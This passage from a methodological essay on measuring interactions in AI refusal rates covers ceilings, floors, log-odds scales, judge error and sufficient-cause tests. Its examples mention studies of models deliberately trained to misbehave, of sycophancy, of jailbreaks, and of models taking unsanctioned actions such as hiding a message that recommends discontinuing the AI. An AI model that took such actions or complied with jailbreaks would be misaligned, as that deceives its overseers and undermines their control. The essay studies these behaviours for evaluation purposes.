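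In percentage points, the system prompt helped Fable 5.1 more than twice as much as the older model (3.74 against 1.76), but in log-odds the gains were much closer (2.06 against 1.79). If we read the printed margins of error as 95% intervals and treat the four results as independent, the two gains differ by about three standard errors in percentage points and about half a standard error in log-odds. Someone working only in percentage points would report that the newer model responds more strongly to the system prompt, when it may just have had more failures left to prevent.

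Compression can also hide an interaction in the opposite direction. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts with neither factor, each factor alone adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and the two together add 4.5 instead of 3. The factors strengthen each other considerably on this scale. But the refusal rate is 97.6% with either factor alone and 99.9% with both, so the interaction contrast is −5.3 points, which looks like partial redundancy.

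### Cells that tie although the models differ

When compression is severe enough, the measured rates become equal. Suppose an untreated model refuses half of a set of plain harmful requests, and each of two factors multiplies the odds of refusal by 1,000, whether or not the other is present. Either factor alone raises the refusal rate to 99.9%, and both together raise it to 99.9999%. Adding the second factor therefore cuts failures from one in a thousand to one in a million.

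With 400 prompts per cell, the experimenter has about a 45% chance of recording roughly 50% for the untreated model and 100% for the other three, which is the redundancy pattern. This result is more misleading than the earlier table in which each factor multiplied the odds by 9, because a tie at 100% looks like an interaction that no change of scale can remove. In the earlier table, all the steps were visible and a change of scale could remove the interaction.

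The same four models could next answer harder prompts, such as jailbreaks that divide every model's odds of refusal by 1,000, and then prompts that divide those odds by a million.

| Prompts | Neither | Either alone | Both | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | −49.8 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% | +49.8 |

On the hardest prompts, the results will often be 0% with neither factor, 0% with either factor alone, and about 50% with both. The floor creates apparent conjunctive dependence, because neither factor seems to do anything without the other. Harder prompts change the apparent pattern just as a lower baseline did earlier, even though the models are the same in every row.

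A floor of 0% harmful replies is the same limit as a ceiling of 100% refusals, so it also makes protective factors look redundant.

A floor also limits which changes an experiment can find. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar outputs to related inputs. They applied these methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, then measured harmful compliance with the StrongREJECT benchmark. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The size of the rise is evidence that the training made the models more compliant. The number of runs that rose is much weaker evidence that such training rarely makes models less compliant, because a score of 0.003 has almost no room to fall.

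The same experiment produced what looks like a large interaction. Consistency training raised sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem) by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base models and changed it by −0.2 points in instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the increase, but the changes alone can't show whether it did or whether the instruction-tuned models had too little room to rise. Both kinds of model had first been trained to be sycophantic, and a model that already confirms 95% of wrong answers cannot rise by 19.8 points however susceptible it is. Protection would be the natural reading if both kinds had started from similar, middling rates.

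### Removing one ingredient from a finished recipe

Ablation usually starts from the finished recipe, where a ceiling is most likely. Suppose a model refuses half of harmful prompts without any of a recipe's five ingredients, and each ingredient multiplies the odds of refusal by 10.

| Ingredients removed | True failure rate | Expected failures in 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 0.004 |
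| One | 0.01% | 0.04 |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| Three | 1% | 4 |
| Four | 9% | 36 |
| All five | 50% | 200 |

A developer who removes the five ingredients one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, has an 82% chance of seeing a perfect score in all five experiments. In that case, none of the ingredients would seem to matter, although removing all five would raise the failure rate to 50%.

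The perfect scores do support the narrower claim that the developer can drop any one ingredient and still see few failures on prompts like those in the test. That may be all the developer needs to know. The claim doesn't extend to harder prompts. If a jailbreak divides the odds of refusal by 1,000, the full recipe refuses 99% of the time and a recipe missing one ingredient refuses 91% of the time, so dropping the ingredient causes about nine times as many failures.

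Near a floor, ablation makes each factor look indispensable. On the hardest prompts in the earlier table, removing either factor lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 0.1%. That loss is real, and a developer who cares about those prompts should keep both. But each factor alone still multiplies the odds of refusal by 1,000, so it would be wrong to infer that either does nothing on its own.

### Log-odds estimates become imprecise

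Converting the rates to log-odds undoes the compression but makes the estimates less precise. The standard error of a rate measured on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Around a rate p, a small change in the rate becomes a change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in log-odds. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of log-odds ≈ 1/√(np(1 − p))

When the success rate p is close to 100%, np(1 − p) is roughly the number of failures, so four failures give a standard error of about 0.5 in log-odds, whether there were 400 prompts or 4,000. The squared standard error of an interaction contrast is the sum of the squared standard errors of its four cells.

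The next table compares two sets of refusal rates, each with 400 prompts per cell. In both, the true contrast in log-odds is zero to within rounding. The smallest detectable interaction is the one that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of finding. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power).

| Refusal rates | Standard error, log-odds | Smallest detectable, log-odds | Standard error, points |
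|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 50, 70% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 4.8 |
| 50, 90, 90, 98.8% | 0.52 | 1.46 | 3.3 |

An interaction of 0.59 means that one factor multiplies the odds by 1.8 times as much when the other is present. An interaction of 1.46 means that it multiplies them by 4.3 times as much. The second row would need about 2,500 prompts per cell to match the precision of the first. The cell at 98.8% contributes three quarters of the variance because it has only about five failures.

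The last column shows the opposite pattern. In percentage points, the table near the ceiling looks more precise, because rates near 100% vary little from one sample of prompts to the next. Its contrast of −31 points is more than nine standard errors from zero. A researcher could easily mistake those narrow error bars for strong evidence about how the factors work.

The figure of 1.46 is also an average of two unequal cases. If the factors strengthen each other by that much, the last cell rises to 99.7%, where 400 prompts produce about one failure. The standard error of the contrast grows to 0.97, and the chance of detecting the interaction drops from 80% to roughly a third. If they weaken each other by the same amount, the last cell falls to 95% and has about 20 failures, so the experiment will almost certainly detect the interaction. Near a ceiling, experiments analyzed in log-odds are much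 better at finding redundancy than reinforcement between factors. This alone could bias a collection of published results toward redundancy.

A large total sample doesn't prevent the problem. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company with 10,000 employees and found an interaction between mentoring and working on-site of 0.87 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.81. Only about 500 employees were both mentored and remote, and 1.1% of them, five or six people, quit. By the formula above, this one cell accounts for more than 90% of the estimate's variance. In alignment experiments, differences between training runs add uncertainty that more prompts can't reduce.

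### Cells with no failures at all

A rate of 100% has no finite log-odds, so researchers usually add a small constant to both the number of refusals and the number of failures before taking the ratio. With 400 refusals and no failures, the result depends heavily on the constant.

| Constant added | Estimated log-odds | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 6.69 | 0.12% |
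| 0.1 | 8.29 | 0.02% |

The choice of constant hardly matters in most cells. With 360 refusals and 40 failures, all three constants give log-odds between 2.17 and 2.20. But if the refusal rates in the four cells are 50%, 90%, 90% and 100%, the interaction contrast is +1.64, +2.31 or +3.90, depending on the constant.

The problem is worse when three cells are at 100%. If the constant gives a perfect score the value L, the contrast is L − L − L + 0 = −L. With a constant of 0.5, the interaction is −6.69, and ten times as many prompts with still no failures would make it −8.99. The data contain no information about differences between the three perfect cells, so the size of this interaction comes entirely from the constant and the number of prompts.

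The usual significance test doesn't reveal the error. With a constant of 0.5, the standard error for three perfect cells is 2.45, so the contrast of −6.69 is significant at the 1% level. With 0.1, the contrast is −8.29, but its standard error is 5.48, so it isn't significant. For the two factors that each multiply the odds by 1,000, the true interaction in log-odds is zero. Yet on the plain prompts, with 400 per cell and a constant of 0.5, more than 95% of experiments would show a significant negative interaction.

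Reporting a bound is safer. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 400 prompts means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.75% and log-odds of success above 4.89. For the four Claude models with perfect scores on 300 election prompts, the bound is 1%, three times the failure rate Anthropic measured for the model without a perfect score. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure.

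Bounds also show how much we can infer about an interaction from a table. If the cells are 50%, 90%, 90% and 100%, and we treat the first three as exact, the contrast in log-odds is at least +0.49 and has no upper limit. The interaction's direction is therefore fairly clear, but its size is unknown. If the cells are 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%, each of the last three log-odds could be anything above 4.89, so the contrast could be any positive or negative number.

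### Ceilings that the judge creates

So far, the measured rate has differed from the true rate only by chance. A human or automated judge who labels the replies can also make mistakes, and these create a ceiling below 100%. Suppose a judge errs 2% of the time in each direction, marking 2% of refusals as harmful and 2% of harmful replies as refusals. Then

measured rate = 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.96p

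A model that refuses everything scores 98%, and one that refuses nothing scores 2%. The table of 50%, 90%, 90% and 98.8%, which has no interaction in log-odds, becomes 50%, 88.4%, 88.4% and 96.8%. In log-odds, these are 0, 2.03, 2.03 and 3.42, so the contrast is −0.64 instead of 0. The log-odds transformation stretches the scale toward 100%, but these scores can't exceed 98%, so it doesn't undo the compression.

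| Judge's error rate in each direction | Log-odds contrast (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.25 |
| 1% | −0.43 |
| 2% | −0.64 |
| 5% | −0.90 |

Near a floor, the same 2% error rate produces a positive interaction instead of a negative one. Refusal rates of 1%, 8.3%, 8.3% and 45% also have no interaction in log-odds, but the judge's errors make it appear to be +0.71. These errors therefore make the factors look redundant near a ceiling and conjunctively dependent near a floor, as compression does when rates are compared in percentage points.

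More prompts make this worse, because they reduce the random error but not the bias. With 400 prompts per cell, the false interaction of −0.64 is 1.7 standard errors from zero and would usually not be statistically significant. With about 1,070, it has an 80% chance of being significant. Africa and Mani list judge error as a limitation of their study, which uses language models to score many of its tests.

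An experimenter who knows the error rate can reverse the formula and recover p, but near the ceiling a small mistake in the assumed rate changes the result a lot. If the judge errs 2% of the time, the corrected contrast is still −0.43 when the experimenter assumes 1%, and it overshoots to +1.72 when the experimenter assumes 3%.

Mislabeled prompts can also lower the ceiling. If 2% of the prompts in a supposedly harmful set are harmless questions that every model answers, no model can score above 98%, and the log-odds contrast for the same four cells is −0.65.

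Near a ceiling, almost all the distortion comes from refusals that the judge marks as harmful. A judge whose only mistake is to mark 2% of refusals as harmful produces a contrast of −0.65, while one who only misses 2% of harmful replies produces +0.02. The experimenter can therefore remove most of the bias by having people reread the replies that the judge marked as harmful. With 400 prompts per cell, the judge who errs 2% of the time in both directions marks about 13 replies as harmful in the best cell, and about eight of those are actually refusals. Across all four cells, people would need to reread about 300 of the 1,600 replies.

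## Is log-odds the right scale for refusal?

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts, whether two factors interact would depend on the scale. Researchers who study yes-or-no behaviour often choose log-odds. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), for instance, uses them to compare how strongly the model, the task, the wording and an assigned persona affect refusals of harmless requests. Log-odds are also the usual default in statistical software, but that is no reason to think the effects of training factors add on this scale.

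### The case from the propensity study

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, argue for log-odds explicitly. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), built 11 simulated environments that each gave a model a chance to do something its users would not want, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 factors independently, including whether the system prompt gave the AI a goal, whether that goal conflicted with the humans' goals, whether the AI faced replacement, and the date. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

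log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline, and each c is the amount that one factor's setting adds to the log-odds.

The team points out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, although the first is a much larger relative change. In log-odds, they are 1.65 and 0.16. The team also thinks changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% should count as about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds.

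Comparing a change from 1% to 5% with one from 50% to 54% is a good argument against percentage points when relative change matters, but it supports several other scales just as well. For example, the first change is also far larger on the logarithm of the rate. The four doublings favor log-odds over these other scales, but only because log-odds measure doublings of the odds by definition.

A more practical argument for log-odds is that rates of unsanctioned behaviour ranged from 0% to nearly 100% across models and environments. A factor could not add the same number of percentage points everywhere, but it could multiply the odds by the same amount.

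*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Telling models to avoid misaligned actions, or to consult humans instead of acting independently, also had large effects. The factor of 1.5 is an odds ratio, so it describes the change in the rate only when the rate is low. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, but it raises 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in one environment, only to about 94.5%.

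The effect of goal conflict in the more capable models came largely from one environment, in which the AI was supposed to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one, which counted as unsanctioned. After Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

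The 12 factors are all features of the situation that a finished model encounters, not training choices, so the study can't show how safety text and preference training combine. Its main equation has no term for a pair of factors, so it assumes additivity instead of testing it. When the team pooled several models or environments, they fitted a separate baseline for each combination but a single effect for each factor across all of them.

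Some of the results conflict with that assumption. Adding irrelevant material to the environment made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less. If this reversal holds within individual environments, no order-preserving change of scale can remove it.

The appendices report one exploratory test for interactions between factors. The team checked whether a model responded more to the likely success of an unsanctioned action when it had a goal, no oversight, or particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions and didn't look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and to average out across models and environments.

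The design made such a test imprecise. Only 15% of samples had an action that would fail, and only 11% had no goal instruction, so fewer than 2% met both conditions. If rates were similar in all four cells, the variance of the interaction estimate would be about five times as large as with cells of equal size.

Another appendix checks how well the equation fits. For a few model-environment pairs, the team drew 30 samples for each of many configurations and estimated how well the best possible formula could predict the outcome. Even with factors specific to each environment, the additive equation captured only about half of what was predictable on average. The rest might come from interactions in log-odds or from details the equation left out, such as which transcripts a model had to review.

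### From a threshold to log-odds

A theory of how refusals arise could support log-odds more directly. Suppose that a model has a latent propensity x to refuse, that random variation ε is added on each occasion, and that the model refuses whenever x + ε is above zero. The refusal rate is

p = P(x + ε > 0) = P(ε > −x)

If ε has a standard logistic distribution, its chance of falling below any value t is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Setting t = −x gives

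p = 1 − 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The odds p/(1 − p) are then eˣ, so the log-odds are x. Two factors whose effects add in the latent propensity also have effects that add in log-odds. A threshold other than zero would only shift x by a constant.

The scale depends on the distribution of ε. If ε is normal, the scale is probit, x = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If ε has a skewed Gumbel distribution, p = 1 − exp(−eˣ), so the scale is complementary log-log, x = ln(−ln(1 − p)). This formula could arise if each harmful prompt triggered a random number of independent warning signals, averaging eˣ, and the model refused whenever there was at least one.

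The next table shows the refusal rate that additivity on each scale predicts for a model with both factors. The first column of predictions is for a model that refuses 40% of prompts with neither factor and 50% with either one alone. The second is for a model that refuses 50% with neither and 90% with either one alone.

| Scale on which the factors add | Both, after 40% and 50% | Both, after 50% and 90% | Failures per 10,000 prompts in the second case |
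|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 60.0% | 98.78% | 122 |
| Probit | 60.0% | 99.48% | 52 |
| Complementary log-log | 61.0% | 99.95% | 5 |

The choice of scale hardly matters when refusal rates are near the middle of their range, but near the ceiling it changes the predicted number of failures by a factor of more than 20. If the factors were additive on the probit scale, a researcher using log-odds would find an interaction of +0.86 and conclude that the factors strengthen each other. If they were additive on the complementary log-log scale, the apparent interaction would be +3.25.

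An ordinary experiment could not easily show which scale is right. With 400 prompts per cell, the three scales predict about 5, 2 and 0.2 failures for the model with both factors. Two failures would fit either log-odds or probit, even if the experimenter knew the other three rates exactly.

The complementary log-log scale also treats refusal and compliance differently. Applying it to the compliance rate instead of the refusal rate changes the prediction from 99.95% to 98.4%. With log-odds or probit, the choice of rate doesn't change the prediction.

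We have a reason to expect logistic variation when a language model chooses between two one-word answers. The model gives each possible next token a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The log-odds of one answer over the other therefore equal the difference between their scores, so anything that adds a fixed amount to that difference adds the same amount to the log-odds.

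The argument for two one-word answers doesn't apply directly to refusal, because a refusal is a property of a whole reply, and a model can phrase it in many ways or begin to comply and then stop. The argument also fails if developers set the model to always choose the highest-scoring token. Each prompt then has a refusal rate of exactly 0% or 100%, and the overall rate depends only on how many prompts lie on each side of the threshold. The distribution of ε therefore reflects which prompts the experimenters chose, and it need not be logistic.

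### Evidence that effects add in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a mechanism that would make effects add in log-odds. Bayes' rule takes a simple form on this scale:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The team treats a model as if it were judging which character it should play. Examples in the prompt supply evidence. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, which shifts the starting log-odds. The effects of the two on the log-odds should therefore add up.

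The team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with five sets of yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism. They varied the number of examples and the strength of the steering. They then fitted the additive formula on some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities.

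This is good evidence that an S-shaped curve with additive inputs fits well here, but a probit curve has almost the same shape. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, and the pattern did not hold under very strong steering.

The mechanism suggests how the effects of training factors might add in log-odds. Safety text in pretraining could raise the starting log-odds of a cautious character, and preference training could then act as evidence for it. This would fit the account by Marks and colleagues, but steering a finished model doesn't test whether two kinds of training combine this way.

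Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, measured log-odds more directly, by calculating the log-odds of one answer over another from the model's token scores instead of sampling replies. They varied many small features of a prompt. Across 16 models, a formula that added the features' separate effects typically explained about three quarters of the variation between new prompts. In an experiment on one model, the separate effects explained 87% of the variance, and including interactions between pairs of features raised this to 97%.

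Small effects are approximately additive on any smooth scale, so additivity among weak cues would not by itself favour log-odds. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the additive predictions often remained useful when many effects combined into a large one. This is stronger evidence for log-odds, although they studied short answers, not refusals.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi et al., 2026) tested additivity in longer replies. The benchmark measures whether a model notices needs that a user implies but doesn't state, across 24 user communication styles. For each of 16 models, the paper plots the log-odds of passing in each style against the average over all models. If the effects of model and style were additive on the log-odds scale, every model's line would have a slope of 1.

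The lines were roughly parallel for the overall score and for two of the three kinds of test, where the standard deviation of the slopes was at most 0.27. For the third kind, the standard deviation was 0.36. Even the roughly parallel lines allowed sizeable interactions. On one kind of test, GPT-5.5 had a slope of 0.84 and several other strong models had slopes above 1.2, so the same change in style moved those models' log-odds at least 40% more than GPT-5.5's.

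These experiments compare prompts, steering and finished models. They make log-odds a reasonable first guess for short answers, but they don't show that the effects of training factors add on that scale.

### Odds ratios do not average

Even if two factors add in log-odds on every prompt, they may not add in the log-odds of the overall refusal rate. Suppose half the prompts in a test are easy and half are hard. With neither factor, the model refuses 90% of the easy prompts and 10% of the hard ones. Each factor multiplies the odds of refusal by 9 on every prompt, whether or not the other is present.

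| Prompts | Neither | Either alone | Both | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 0 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| All | 50% | 74.4% | 94.9% | +0.80 |

A researcher who sees only the last row would conclude that each factor makes the other more effective. With 400 prompts per cell, the false interaction is about 2.7 standard errors from zero if we treat the replies as independent, and adding prompts would make it look more certain.

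The error arises because the pooled rate of 50% is an average of 90% and 10%, where the S-shaped curve is flatter than at 50%. The first factor therefore raises the pooled rate less than it would if the model refused every prompt half the time. Once that factor is present, the model refuses the hard prompts half the time, so adding the second factor has more effect.

The direction of the error depends on the baseline. If the model initially refuses 10% of easy prompts and 0.14% of hard ones, the pooled refusal rates are 5.1% with neither factor, 25.6% with either one alone and 50% with both. The false interaction is now −0.80 in log-odds.

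Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 5 in each of two equal groups, but by only 4.1 in the two groups combined. The trial assigns treatment at random, so confounding does not cause the difference. Likewise, giving every model the same prompts would not prevent the problem in an alignment experiment.

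*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that, for a single factor, noncollapsibility pulls the odds ratio toward no effect but never past it. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the true effect of each factor is 2.20 in log-odds. The pooled effect is 1.07 when the other factor is absent and 1.86 when it is present, so both estimates are too small but have the right sign. But an interaction is the difference between two effects, which may shrink by different amounts, so pooling can produce an interaction of either sign where none exists.

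*Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that a pooled odds ratio generally depends on the whole distribution of baseline risk, not just its average. The same is true of the false interaction. Suppose prompt difficulty in log-odds had the same average and spread as before, but were normally distributed instead of forming two clusters. The pooled rates would be 50%, 78.3%, 78.3% and 94.0%, and the false interaction would fall from +0.80 to +0.17. The problem is likely to be worst in tests that mix obviously harmful requests with difficult jailbreaks.

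In percentage points, the pooled contrast of −3.8 is the average of the contrasts for easy prompts (−7.7) and hard prompts (0), so this problem doesn't arise. This is one argument for comparing rates directly, although rates are still compressed near a ceiling.

Another solution is to average the log-odds of individual prompts instead of their rates. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) shows that a similar form of averaging preserves an odds ratio that is the same in every group. However, this would require many replies to each prompt, and perfect scores would again be a problem.

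### Giving each prompt its own baseline

The usual remedy is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effects of the factors while allowing each prompt to have its own baseline. For prompt j, the equation is

log-odds of refusal = b + uⱼ + s·S + t·T + d·S·T

S is 1 if the model had safety text in pretraining and 0 otherwise, and T is defined the same way for preference training. The coefficients s and t are the effects of each factor alone, and d is the interaction on an individual prompt. The baseline uⱼ is high for prompts that models readily refuse and low for those they tend to answer. In the regression, the uⱼ come from a shared distribution, usually a normal one, instead of each being estimated freely.

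*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses this method to study whether user pressure makes a model give in. Each test item appeared under five pressure conditions, so it had its own baseline. The variance between items was 2.745 and the threshold model's logistic variance was 3.29, so items accounted for about 45% of the combined variance. Pressure also interacted with the conversation's turn setting, and the evidence for this was strong even after adjusting for items. The method can therefore detect an interaction as well as guard against a false one.

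Prompts don't always differ this much. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests refusals of biological research questions, reports a variance between prompts of only 0.405. If prompt difficulty is roughly normally distributed, pooling those prompts would shrink the effect of a single factor by about 6%. *RefusalBench* uses standard errors that account for repeated replies to the same prompt, rather than a mixed model. This corrects the uncertainty, but the odds ratio is still pooled across prompts, so the method works best when prompts are similar.

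A mixed model still assumes a logistic curve, and with few replies per prompt its results can also depend on the assumed distribution of uⱼ. A normal distribution would fit poorly if the test had one cluster of easy prompts and another of hard ones. The experimenter could instead record each prompt's type and include it in the regression.

The equation above also assumes that a factor changes the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. This may be wrong if, for example, preference training helps with plain requests but not with jailbreaks. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of when a model reasons before answering, relaxes this assumption by letting both the baseline and the effect of the experimental condition differ between questions. A model this flexible requires more data.

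Prompts or models with no failures remain a problem. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which measures harmful actions by models that use software tools, gave each model its own baseline in a logistic regression. Three models had no harmful outcomes, so their baselines had no finite value. The regression excluded them, so its estimates describe only the other 27 models and not the three with the best records.

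Järviniemi and colleagues avoided infinite baselines by starting from a prior distribution, so their regression could include models like GPT-5, which took no unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 environments. But the prior can't supply the missing information. The team left six of the 23 models out of one comparison because those models' results mostly reflected the choice of prior.

### What would justify a scale?

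A researcher can justify a scale by showing that it follows from how the model produces the behaviour. Token scores provide a good argument for log-odds when the model chooses between two short answers to a fixed prompt. To extend the argument to refusal across a mixed set of prompts, the researcher would also need to explain how token scores become whole replies and how difficulty varies between prompts, and to assume that refusal reflects a single trait.

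Researchers can also look for a scale on which effects are additive across many conditions. One 2×2 table is not enough, because some scale will make it additive whenever each factor helps both with and without the other. A single scale that made dozens of tables additive, across different factors, prompts and base models, would be much harder to dismiss as a coincidence. Researchers would need to choose the scale before examining the interaction they care about, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they want.

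The propensity study would be a good place to start, since its team has released the code and transcripts. Other researchers could use the 66 pairs formed by its 12 factors to test which scale (log-odds, probit or complementary log-log) needs the fewest interactions to predict new samples. To justify a scale for training factors, they would need similar data from models trained in different ways.

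Sometimes the decision that a result will inform determines the right scale, even without a theory of how the model works. If every harmful reply does the same amount of harm, for example, percentage points are the right choice. A developer who wants to predict how well a training method will work on a different base model needs a scale on which the method's effect stays the same when the baseline refusal rate changes. Log-odds may be that scale, but the developer can find out only by applying the method to base models with different refusal rates.

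## Can rates show that two factors are needed together?

For a yes-or-no outcome, a rate is also a count. If a model refuses 45% of 1,000 harmful prompts, it has refused 450 particular prompts, and changing the scale doesn't change that number. Loftus objected to conclusions about a hidden quantity behind the rate, so his objection doesn't apply to questions about the prompts themselves, such as whether a model refuses some of them only if its training included both factors. Epidemiologists have tests that can sometimes answer this question from the four rates alone.

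### The public-health case for percentage points

Berrington de González and Cox give a practical reason to compare probabilities directly, which is that differences between them translate into numbers of people at risk. Their example is a Swedish study of lung cancer. Compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people with both exposures 43.1 times. If the two relative risks multiplied, the last figure would be 21.7 × 10.2, or about 221. If the extra risks added, it would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. The observed 43.1 was significantly below 221 but not significantly different from 30.9.

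The exposures therefore interact on one scale and perhaps not on the other, and Berrington de González and Cox note that biological knowledge rarely settles which scale is right. The Swedish researchers didn't need to settle it, because they wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos should get special help to stop smoking. If the extra risks are additive, smoking causes about as many additional cancers per thousand people with asbestos exposure as without it, so a special programme isn't necessary.

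A developer can reason the same way. In the earlier example, two factors each multiply the odds of refusal by 9, and the refusal rate is 1% with neither factor, 8.3% with either one and 45% with both. Preference training adds 73 refusals per 1,000 harmful prompts in a model without safety text and 367 in a model with it. The interaction in log-odds is zero, but a developer who can give preference training to only one of the two models should still choose the one with safety text.

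Berrington de González and Cox also reject the view that only nonremovable interactions matter. Researchers who took that view would accept only a reversal as evidence and, because reversals are fairly rare, would overlook other important interactions.

### From four rates to individual prompts

The tests come from a model of causation by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) describes the model as a set of "sufficient causes", each a combination of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. Epidemiologists often draw each combination as a pie. For refusal, one pie might contain safety text, preference training and a certain wording of the request, while another might contain only an obviously dangerous topic.

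Different sets of pies can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model with either factor or both refuses a prompt. There could be one pie for each factor, or three pies: the first factor without the second, the second without the first, and both together. VanderWeele and Richardson therefore say that two factors have a sufficient-cause interaction only if every possible set of pies includes one that contains both. They prove that this holds exactly when, in at least one case, the outcome occurs with both factors but not with either one alone.

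Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe a similar definition by the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, which required only that some cases need both factors and did not specify the mechanism. VanderWeele (2012) used such a definition to ask whether pairs of infections act together to cause diarrhoea. The outcome can also be good, such as refusing a harmful prompt. For protective treatments, *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* counts the absence of disease as the outcome and looks for people who stay well with both treatments but not with either alone.

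Earlier tests assumed that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derived tests without that assumption. The argument for two factors is short. Start with the share of prompts that the model with both factors refuses, p₁₁. Remove any that the model with only the first factor also refuses, which is at most p₁₀. Then remove any that the model with only the second factor refuses, which is at most p₀₁. The models refuse the remaining prompts with both factors but not with either one alone, so

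share refused with both but with neither one alone ≥ p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁

For the rates of 1%, 8.3%, 8.3% and 45%, the bound is 45 − 8.3 − 8.3, or about 28%. This means that for at least 28% of the prompts, the model with both factors refuses while each model with one factor answers.

The bound allows for the odd case of a prompt that the model refuses with neither factor, answers with either one alone, and refuses again with both. Subtracting p₀₀ as well excludes such prompts and lowers the bound to about 27%. VanderWeele and Richardson connect this stricter version to genetics, where researchers look for traits that appear only when two gene variants are both present.

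### If neither factor ever does harm

The bound improves if neither factor ever turns a refusal into compliance. Only six patterns are then possible for a prompt.

| Pattern | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contribution to the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | 0 |
| First factor is enough, second is not | answers | refuses | answers | refuses | 0 |
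| Second factor is enough, first is not | answers | answers | refuses | refuses | 0 |
| Either factor is enough | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses | −1 |
| Refuses only with both | answers | answers | answers | refuses | +1 |
| Never refuses | answers | answers | answers | answers | 0 |

Averaging the last column over all prompts gives

interaction contrast = share refused only with both − share for which either factor is enough

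The share refused only with both factors is therefore at least p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is 29.3% in the example. It is at most 36.7%, the refusal rate with both factors minus the rate with one.

VanderWeele and Richardson call the assumption strong because it must hold for every individual, not just on average. It could easily fail in alignment training. For example, preference training that rewards helpful answers might raise the overall refusal rate but still lead a model to answer a few harmful prompts it used to refuse.

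Even if many prompts are refused only with both factors, either factor may still have an effect alone. For the stricter claim that neither does, Berrington de González and Cox describe a simple model in which three cells have the same average and only the cell with both factors differs. They suggest testing the data separately against this model and against additivity, since the data may fit one, both or neither. With 400 prompts per cell, the rates in the example would fit neither. The gap between 1% and 8.3% is about five standard errors, and the contrast of 29.3 points is about nine.

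### Why the log-odds can still add up

These prompts need both factors, even though the factors don't interact in log-odds. These statements can both be true because the need for both factors is a property of individual prompts, while the interaction is defined on a latent scale.

If we remove the random variation from the earlier threshold model, an AI model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. Each factor raises the propensity to refuse by 2.20. If a prompt starts 3 units below the threshold, neither factor alone is enough to cause a refusal, but the two together are. If it starts 1 unit below, either factor is enough. The factors' effects add in both cases, and whether refusal requires one factor or both depends on how far below the threshold the prompt started.

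Applying this model to the three baselines from earlier gives the following shares of prompts.

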